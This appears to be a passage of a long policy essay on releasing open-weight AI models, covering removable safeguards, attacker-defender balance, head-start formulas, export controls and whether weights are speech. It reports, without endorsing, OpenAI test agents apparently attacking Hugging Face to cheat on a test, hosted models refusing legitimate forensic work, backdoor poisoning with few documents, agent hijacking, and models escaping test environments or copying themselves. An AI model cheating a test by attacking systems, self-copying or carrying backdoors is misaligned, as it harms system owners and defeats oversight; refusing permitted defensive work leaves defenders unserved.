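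Hacking ability is much harder to remove. Someone looking for a security flaw has to read code closely and work out what it will do in unusual conditions, and good programmers do the same to prevent flaws. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defence among the closely intertwined abilities for which the effect of filtering is an open question. A developer could remove articles about attacks from the training data, but an excellent programming model might work out much of their content.

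OpenAI's results point the same way. Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises barely improved it. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers are trying to fix these faults because they also make a model worse at ordinary work. So the reassuring 2025 result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about later models. GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own, is already an example of how quickly open models can improve.

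### What the developer decides

These experiments support a limited claim against neutrality. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design on the same amount of text, and the models' knowledge of biology differed because of what the researchers had left out. In Morrow's terms, a developer's choice of training data affects how much a harmful act will cost once the model is public. If a user restores the missing knowledge and does harm with it, that user is to blame, but the developer strongly influenced whether restoring it took an afternoon or a team of specialists.

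The developer still can't choose what each user turns the model into, or guarantee that the gaps it leaves in the model won't be filled. A gap that stops a novice might hardly slow down a government laboratory.

### A test result that would justify release

OpenAI could defend publishing gpt-oss because the model was too weak to be very dangerous even after modification. That defense will stop working as models improve, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High capability threshold. The defense would apply to a stronger model only if that model were still weak in the dangerous areas.

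To show this, a developer could give the model to independent testers with the money and skill of a serious attacker. The testers would retrain it, connect it to good tools and supply it with relevant documents. Release would be defensible if the most dangerous version they could produce gave people little more help than they could already get, and if the total risk from open models stayed below a limit set in advance. For biology, this would mean that neither novices nor trained biologists did appreciably better with the modified model than with models already available. For hacking, the modified model would have to get little further through realistic, defended networks than existing open models do.

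The result would need a margin of safety, since attackers will have better tools in a year and the weights will still be public. Every tester would also have to fail, because if one well-funded team succeeded, a similar team outside the test could do the same and share its version with everyone else.

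## Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

A model whose refusals anyone can remove might still make people safer if it helps defenders more than attackers. Nvidia's letter of July 2026 made roughly this claim. The usual argument is that far more people want to protect computers than to break into them, so if everyone has good tools, thousands of defenders should find the flaws before a few criminals do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this argument but also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term.

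The standard reply is that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everything (*Tipping the Scales* (2025)). Suppose a company's software has 200 serious flaws, and a model helps the company fix 95 percent of them. An attacker with the same model needs to find only one of the ten that remain. Having more defenders than attackers doesn't help much if no defender finds those ten.

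An attacker needs only one success to get into a system, but may then have to complete several steps without being noticed, which can shift the odds in the defender's favor. Suppose an intruder has to complete five steps and has a 20 percent chance of being noticed at each. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If AI monitoring doubles the chance of being noticed at each step to 40 percent, the chance of finishing unnoticed falls to about 8 percent.

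*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests where they attacked and defended computers at the same time. The agents' success rates at defending and at breaking in did not differ significantly when a defence counted only if it kept the service running. That is some evidence against a large advantage for attackers, but the contests favoured defenders. Attackers had only 15 minutes, which was often too short for an attack with several stages, and defending agents could change the system immediately, which a hospital usually can't do.

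### When publication helps defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a better way to approach the question than counting people. They wrote it after the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of two students who replicated GPT-2 objected that such delays often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should first check whether AI resembles software flaws in the relevant ways. Their framework comes down to roughly four questions:

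1. Would attackers have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other? If so, publishing it adds little to the danger. If defenders would have got it anyway, publishing adds little to safety either.
2. Can each side use it? Some knowledge is useless without money, equipment or skill.
3. Does a fix exist?
4. How fast can the fix spread? The owner of a website can repair it for everyone at once, but somebody has to replace door locks one at a time.

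They don't accept "someone else will publish it soon" as an excuse for publishing. They think a researcher should instead ask what the whole field should do, so that researchers don't use each release to justify the next.

The first two questions imply that publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to produce it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, this group includes people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. A rich government is probably outside the zone because it has other ways to get a similar model. A small security firm and a competent criminal gang are both inside it.

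### A software flaw

Publishing a software flaw, after giving the maker time to fix it, tends to help defenders, because attackers often find such flaws on their own, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs update themselves over the internet.

But many organisations install patches slowly. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws that a US government catalogue lists as known to have been used by attackers, down from 38 percent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. It also says attackers are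 using AI to cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

These figures predate the latest models, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes that the researchers blamed slow patching more than AI for the change. The security firm Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that the average attack comes a week before the patch (Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox*, 2026). A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower that mean a lot, but even faster patching can't stop attacks that come before a patch exists.

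Publishing a model also differs from publishing a flaw, because a model can find many flaws. Suppose the maintainers of a program learn of 20 serious flaws a month and fix them all. After a new model is released, they learn of 60 a month and, with its help, fix 30. They are fixing more flaws than before, but after six months they have 180 unfixed flaws, which attackers can find with the same model.

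This could be temporary. Old code has a finite number of serious flaws, so the backlog might eventually shrink and leave the program safer than it was. The same model could therefore help attackers more for a year or two and defenders more after that.

A lot depends on whether models speed up fixing flaws as much as finding them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests that the most credible near-term uses of open models are fairly modest, such as sorting reports, drafting patches, writing tests and examining private code that a company can't send to an outside service. Most of these uses help with fixing. But if a cheap model raises many false alarms, checking them can take more time than the model saves.

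### A virus

Some viruses have no good fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that we still have no vaccine for HIV. Even if scientists can design a vaccine, they have to test it, factories have to make it, and a great many people have to take it. A model that saved three months of laboratory work would still leave most of the delay.

Knowing how to attack may also be little use for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of nuclear weapons, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anybody build a better bunker. Biology is a less extreme case, since understanding a virus can help treat it, but many of the best defences don't require a dangerous model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks, though she stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert.

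Open release also helps defenders more when there are many of them, because vetting them all would be hard. Thousands of companies and volunteers maintain software, whereas far fewer laboratories develop vaccines, and those laboratories could get vetted access much more easily. So an open release helps defenders less in biology than in software, while a single successful biological attack could do far more harm.

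Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that we can probably wait for a small disaster before restricting open models. Hacking would cause billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then act. Most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, so AI would presumably make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and the first deaths would be a warning. The post concedes that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody might try it between those two points. A ban passed after the warning also wouldn't remove the weights that people had already downloaded. Waiting is a reasonable risk for hacking but a much worse one for pandemics.

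Shevlane and Dafoe describe a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful and hard to change. Software to detect fake voices might exist, but using it could require monitoring everyone's calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking largely of AI that imitates people. Models can now find and repair software flaws themselves, so part of AI now falls within software security, where the case for openness is strongest.

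### What Hugging Face used its open model for

Supporters of open weights often cite Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. The company had access to frontier models, contrary to Philip Rathle's remark to Cybernews. But according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysis required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' guardrails blocked. Fortune (2026) reports that the company tried Fable and Anthropic's Opus, and that the two refused "a large part of that work".

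Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, the model worked out what the attackers had touched, which would normally have taken days, and the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. An AI monitoring system, whose model Hugging Face doesn't name, had already flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face also closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, but it doesn't credit GLM-5.2 with any of that. The open model helped investigators understand what happened, but it would be an exaggeration to say it stopped the attack.

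Even so, this is a real advantage of open weights. Reading a log probably doesn't require the strongest model, and a somewhat weaker one that would do the job was more useful than a stronger one that refused.

However, the case shows very little about the balance between attack and defence. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, so the attackers were not criminals using the same open weights as the defenders. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on a test, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). One defender's success with GLM-5.2 also doesn't show how many attackers are using it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, and if it will discuss attack code with investigators, it may well do the same for criminals.

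Providers could fix much of the problem without releasing any models openly, by approving companies like Hugging Face in advance. Hugging Face says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. This is good advice for a company with plenty of chips and engineers, but a village clinic would probably need somebody else to run the model for it.

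### Do defenders get enough time to prepare?

Open models trail closed ones by some months, so defenders might use the stronger closed models to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to download. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so trying to keep that ability from criminals indefinitely would require more and more intrusive controls and still fail. A short delay is more realistic, but it helps only if people use it to strengthen their defences.

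Early private access to a model seems to have worked for some companies. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used Anthropic's Mythos to find and patch flaws in their products, and Lawfare suggests that a few weeks' lead might have been enough.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out what such a head start requires. Defenders have to put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers get a similar model some other way, perhaps by stealing one or using a foreign one. If both times are random with a constant chance per unit of time, the probability that defenders make it is

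μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, 1/μ is the average time defenders need, and 1/λ is the average time attackers need to find a substitute. The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit. The rest is the chance that somebody finishes before the public release. For a head start of six months, the formula gives these results:

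| Defenders need, on average | Attackers need a year on average | Attackers need three months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 73% | 49% |
| Two years | 18% | 10% |

A longer head start has limited benefit for defenders who are slower than attackers. If defenders need two years and attackers need one, extending the head start from six months to two years raises the defenders' chance from 18 to 32 percent, and no head start could raise it above a third.

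Many important defenders are slow. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that Anthropic's first partners for Mythos were at the leading edge of the software industry, while hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often have old systems and few security staff. An account with Anthropic wouldn't be enough for a hospital, which would also need tools built for its equipment and people who can supervise them without interrupting patient care. Careful administrators also test patches before installing them, because a bad patch can do damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

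Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for suitable tools, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Without work like this, a lag of four to seven months mostly protects organisations that were already fairly well protected. The median patching time is 43 days, well under four months, but attackers can target organisations that take a year.

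Restricting a model can put defenders behind attackers. Suppose that without a public release, well-funded attackers take six months on average to get an equivalent model, while small defenders take two years. After one year, only about 14 percent of those attackers would still lack one, compared with 61 percent of the defenders. An immediate release would help a much larger share of the defenders, but it would also help nearly all the petty criminals, who had no other way to get such a model. Commey cautions that the result doesn't by itself favour release.

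Commey also compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing weights with minimal restrictions, under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of cases when the assumptions varied over a narrow range and in 32 percent when they varied over a wide one. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they shift too much to be a basis for choosing a policy. They do show that theory alone won't settle which policy is best, so the speed of attackers and defenders has to be measured.

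The head start could also disappear. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. If open models caught up with closed ones, defenders would have no stronger model to prepare with.

### The comparison with open-source software

Mark Zuckerberg has argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people look for flaws and fix them sooner, as can happen with open-source software. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation made a similar point to Cybernews, saying that people can fix flaws that everyone can see.

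Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) accept part of this in *Open-Access AI*. Outsiders can test an open model thoroughly, look for bias and publish what they find, but repairing the model is harder. They can often trace a bug in Linux to particular lines of code, but they usually can't trace a fault in an open-weight model to its training data, because the developer hasn't published the data. They can fine-tune their own copy, but they can't confidently offer the change as an improvement to the original, and they may have to redo the work for the next version.

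The more important difference is who the flaw harms. A hospital that leaves a bug in its web server is the likely victim, so it has a reason to install the patch. But if a model helps people write ransomware, the criminal using it decides whether to update, and someone else is harmed. Releasing a fixed version doesn't protect the victims if the criminal keeps using the old one.

The comparison therefore works for faults that hurt a model's own users, such as bad medical advice or leaked data, because honest users will want the corrected version. It also works for the ordinary software around the model, which maintainers can patch like any other program. It fails for misuse, where the victim's computer usually needs the repair, and better models help only if someone makes it.

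### Measuring the race

The most direct evidence would be a record, for each major open release, of when attackers first used the model, which flaws they exploited, and what share of the affected systems was still unpatched at the time. Researchers would need separate figures for hospitals, utilities and small firms, since the median can look good even if a minority patches very slowly. If the unpatched share fell from one release to the next, even among the slowest organisations, the claim that defenders are keeping up would be much more convincing.

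Falling repair times wouldn't prove that open models were the cause, because defenders might be using closed ones. To test this, researchers could randomly assign a few hundred open-source projects to three equal groups. One group would get a hosted closed model, another would get an open model and the hardware to run it, and the third would carry on as before. After a year, researchers could compare how quickly each group fixed serious flaws and how many of its fixes broke something. If the closed model worked just as well and rarely refused legitimate work, defence would be a weak reason to publish the weights.

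Before any attack, governments should find out how long they would need in a pandemic to detect an unfamiliar virus, distribute protective equipment and produce a vaccine. They could do this by running exercises. If they would need more than a year, a lead of several months over open models is too short, unless preparations start well before anyone builds the dangerous model.

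## Whether limits on release can be enforced

Defenders get a head start only if someone can delay the model's release. After publication, a government can still regulate the sites that store the weights, the clouds that run them and the businesses that use them. It can also restrict the chips needed to train the next model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

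Whether a limit on release can be enforced depends on what it is meant to achieve. A government that cannot prevent a release may still be able to delay it or reduce how many people use the model afterwards.

### The developer, before publication

A release can be prevented completely only before publication, while the weights are still on the developer's own machines. At that point, unless the weights are stolen, a government with authority over the developer can stop the release with a written order. There are few developers to watch, because hardly anyone can afford to train a model like Kimi K3.

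In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can act against a hosted model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the order came as an unpublished letter. A second letter on 26 June made an exception for "certain trusted partners", and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

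Such a letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

A government that controls closed models too abruptly gives customers a reason to choose models that nobody can switch off. President Macron warned at the G7 summit that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, that would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Lawfare reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate". Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable was switched off.

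The US government also has no comparable authority over Moonshot or Z.ai. It can try to influence them through their suppliers and customers, but this is much less direct.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model. That would deter curious people but do little to stop a determined attacker. People could still share the file through ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, or directly, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA. Kimi K3's file is far larger, but copying it over a one-gigabit connection takes only about three and a half hours.

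Removing an openly released model would not remove the models derived from it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that people have derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Anyone enforcing a limit would have to decide how much a model must change before it is treated as a different one.

Cloud providers are a better place to enforce limits on the largest models, since few people own the roughly two dozen H100s that K3 needs. A company that serves K3 can monitor its customers, and the law could require it to check who they are. A company that only rents out the machines sees much less, because the customer runs the software. Customers can also rent machines in another country.

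Checks at cloud providers become less effective as small models improve. If Epoch AI is right that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year, these checks might delay unvetted users' access to those abilities by about a year. That delay is useful, but less so if a regulator mistakes it for a permanent barrier.

### Chips and distillation

Chip controls don't affect weights that are already public, but they can affect how good future ones are. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a highly capable model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It credits better memory management and synthetic data. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* considers computing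 power the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are close. Huawei can still make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can.

Both could be right. DeepSeek's success shows that a developer can build a strong model despite a shortage of chips, but a developer that has learned to use chips efficiently would presumably do better still with more of them. So chip controls probably delay strong open models. They also slow down work on translation as much as work on hacking.

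American chip controls may make Chinese models somewhat weaker, but they may also encourage open release. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups with limited access to chips find it hard to serve customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models for customers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American export bans.

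Closed developers also control the output of their own models, which rivals can use to train theirs. According to the Manhattan Institute, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. CEPA reports that the companies behind the July letter rejected the charge that K3 is based on stolen material. A developer can close fraudulent accounts and look for customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, but it can't easily stop a patient rival who spreads the requests over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

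### Commercial users

American officials have also considered restricting the companies that use Chinese models. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the White House could sanction Chinese labs. According to Just Security, Senator Josh Hawley went further with a bill to ban all imports and exports of AI models, including open ones, between the United States and China.

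A rule like this would reduce use by large companies, which have lawyers and auditors and don't want to lose government contracts. But, as Amodei argued, it would do little to stop attackers.

The rule makes more sense as protection for the businesses themselves. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on two American models. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws if the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic such as Tibet. A developer could also plant a hidden weakness, and research by Anthropic and AISI suggests that as few as 250 poisoned training documents would be enough. The Manhattan Institute, which collects these findings, acknowledges there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model.

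These are reasons to be careful about particular models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same CAISI tests.

Deciding whom a ban covers would be hard. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor's coding model, which was built on Kimi K2.5, is an example of the second case. A ban could do considerable harm, since nearly half the founders who answered a survey by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban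 to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices.

### If others will publish anyway

One objection to restricting release is that a developer in another country, such as Moonshot in China, may soon publish a similar model anyway. This objection is quite strong against one country acting alone. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. If the United States barred its developers from releasing open-weight models, most users would still have many models to choose from.

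But the "others" who can publish a frontier model are a handful of companies, most of them Chinese. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop the Chinese ones, by law or by other means. The objection therefore depends on what Washington and Beijing choose to do. Together they could prevent most frontier releases, although a developer in France or elsewhere might still catch up.

It also doesn't affect the case for delay. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral about open weights, argues that keeping closed models about six months ahead of open ones would limit even the danger of an AI takeover. If the closed models were under control by the time a dangerous open model appeared, they could warn people about it and help them prepare.

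A hypothetical example shows when delaying a release is worthwhile. Suppose a new model would do $30 million of harm in its first month, and defenders' repairs would reduce the monthly harm by $5 million each month. The total harm over six months would be 30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = $105 million. Honest users would gain $10 million a month from the model. If the developer gives defenders the model first, and they make repairs at the same pace during the delay, the monthly harm will start at a lower level when the model is released.

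| Delay | Harm after release | Harm avoided | Lost by honest users | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $75 million | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 3 months | $30 million | $75 million | $30 million | $45 million |
| 5 months | $5 million | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 8 months | none | $105 million | $80 million | $25 million |

If a rival publishes an equivalent model after one month, a planned five-month delay ends early and the gain falls from $50 million to $20 million. But if defenders do nothing with the time, all $105 million of harm still occurs later, and each month of delay costs honest users $10 million.

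The table also shows that a delay can be too long. With these numbers, each month after the fifth does more harm than good. An official deciding whether to extend a delay may still favor a longer one, because people will blame the official for a release that goes wrong but will hardly notice the benefits they lost to the delay. A fixed end date that the official could extend only with new evidence would help.

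### What Beijing has decided

China's government is in the best position to restrict open weights, and it has been sending mixed signals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites an early July 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed curbing overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. On 17 July, Xi Jinping endorsed both openness and control in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July.

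Webster infers that Chinese officials didn't regard K3 or GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would change their minds, since the authorities already monitor online activity closely and running the best models takes expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change their minds.

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. A leading model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

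- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as large enough for the curbs to cover. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the proposed bans include AI with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, escaping from a closed test environment or copying itself. This fits Webster's guess that cyber risk would worry Beijing most.

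The Commerce Ministry published an explanation, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry says it wants to encourage open source, so developers who publish a restricted AI technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they filed the form. The controls wouldn't apply to anything already in the public domain. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app or API, because the technology would stay in China. Installing the model abroad would count as an export.

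The Chinese ministry considers whether the technology itself leaves the country. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, in which the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's access to a hosted model as an export.

Colville says the key question is whether the new system will amount to extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. An automatic licence would become a means of control if officials began refusing to issue it. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow of models, though it isn't doing so now. These readings are compatible, but Thorbecke's seems to fit the draft better, since the ministry made a deliberate effort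 to make publication easy.

Part of the system has been in force since 16 October. Companies must now register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no such interim registration in any earlier revision of the catalogue, and suggests that Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license. Two days after the public consultation closed on 15 November, the law firm still described the catalogue as a draft and warned companies not to rely on the proposed exceptions yet.

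Beijing also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to allow the open release of Chinese models. Lawfare compares the models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries twenty years ago. One buyer, Ethiopia, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. Unlike that equipment, the models can be copied for free, but a country that builds its public services on them will still want the next version.

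### American and European rules

The Biden administration made the first American attempt to control the export of model weights in January 2025. Its rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted weights that the developer had "published", as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model to one foreign partner, but not to post it online for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this gap.

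The gap is less absurd if we assume that no American developer would give away its best model. But it rewarded the less controllable choice. The Chinese draft handles this better because it requires a licence for publication, even if the licence is automatic.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. That August, Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Less than a year later, the administration was imposing export controls on a closed model and discussing sanctions on the Chinese developers of open ones. CAISI's testing may partly explain the change. CNAS (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, and says that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

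The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. If a developer releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

Most of this leniency ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese thresholds. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are open. The larger gpt-oss model probably falls below this threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours of H100 time, which would amount to about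 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations even at full 16-bit speed.

A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the European Commission but doesn't need its permission to publish. The Commission can later tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. That is a serious power over a hosted model, but for an open model it can only stop the developer's own distribution, so protection has to come almost entirely from testing before release.

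Three jurisdictions have now set thresholds based on computing power, but these are not an agreement about what is safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when Americans needed a licence to export strong encryption software and the government counted posting it online as an export. The rules didn't work well, since Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread around the world soon after its release in 1991.

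Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued the government. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left open whether national security could justify the restrictions.

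The encryption cases helped discourage a ban but didn't settle the law. The political lesson the Atlantic Council draws from the period is that officials notice a misuse, blame the technology and try to ban it too quickly. It wants regulators to police conduct instead of code. That is good advice when the police can catch the offender, but it's less helpful against an anonymous attacker in a country that won't extradite.

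Weights are also less like speech than source code is. Programmers read one another's source code to learn how it works, but nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Researchers do study and build on weights, though, and a developer may publish a model partly to show that a method works. Even if weights count as speech, the government could regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function.

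In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. For weights, that would mean a short deadline for the regulator and a prompt hearing before a judge. An unpublished letter like the one Anthropic received would be a poor example to follow.

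A rule aimed at function would also have to be proportionate. American courts would ask whether it serves an important public interest and whether it restricts substantially more speech than necessary. European courts would ask similar questions, including whether a milder measure would work and whether the benefit justifies the burden. A ban on all open weights would probably fail these tests, because most models can't do anything very dangerous. A three-month delay on releasing a model that builds complete cyberattacks in tests would have a much better chance of passing.

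This makes the futility objection a legal problem as well as a practical one. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, a judge may reasonably ask what the restriction achieves. The government would need evidence that releasing the model would add to the risk from models already available, or at least that defenders would use the extra time the restriction gives them.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

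A government can also influence releases by offering developers something they want. The leading American labs are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats without being sued for collusion. They have some reason to worry, because one remedy for the unilateralist's curse would have developers vote on whether any of them should publish, and a vote against publishing would be an agreement among competitors to keep a product off the market.

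The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes that labs commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in return for using the safe harbour. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so developers cannot plan for them.

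This has a practical advantage over a ban because it doesn't depend on the Chinese government. A lab that broke its promise could lose the legal protection, and withdrawing that protection is easier than chasing copies of a file. The evaluation would also come before publication, when it can still prevent harm.

Suitable models would be hard to find, however, because they would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the labs' valuable methods. The Manhattan Institute believes that such models exist but concedes that the range may be narrow. It could also shrink. The best Chinese open models are only months behind the best closed models, so a two-year-old American model won't attract many users, while a recent one may be good at hacking.

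Any version of the trade also has to settle what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the lab keeps its antitrust protection anyway, it benefits without publishing anything and might not mind failing. If it would lose the protection, it has a strong reason to pressure the evaluators to pass the model.

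## How much evidence should be needed to block a release

An independent evaluation may be inconclusive, and any rule about release has to cover that case. A burden of proof does so by determining which side loses.

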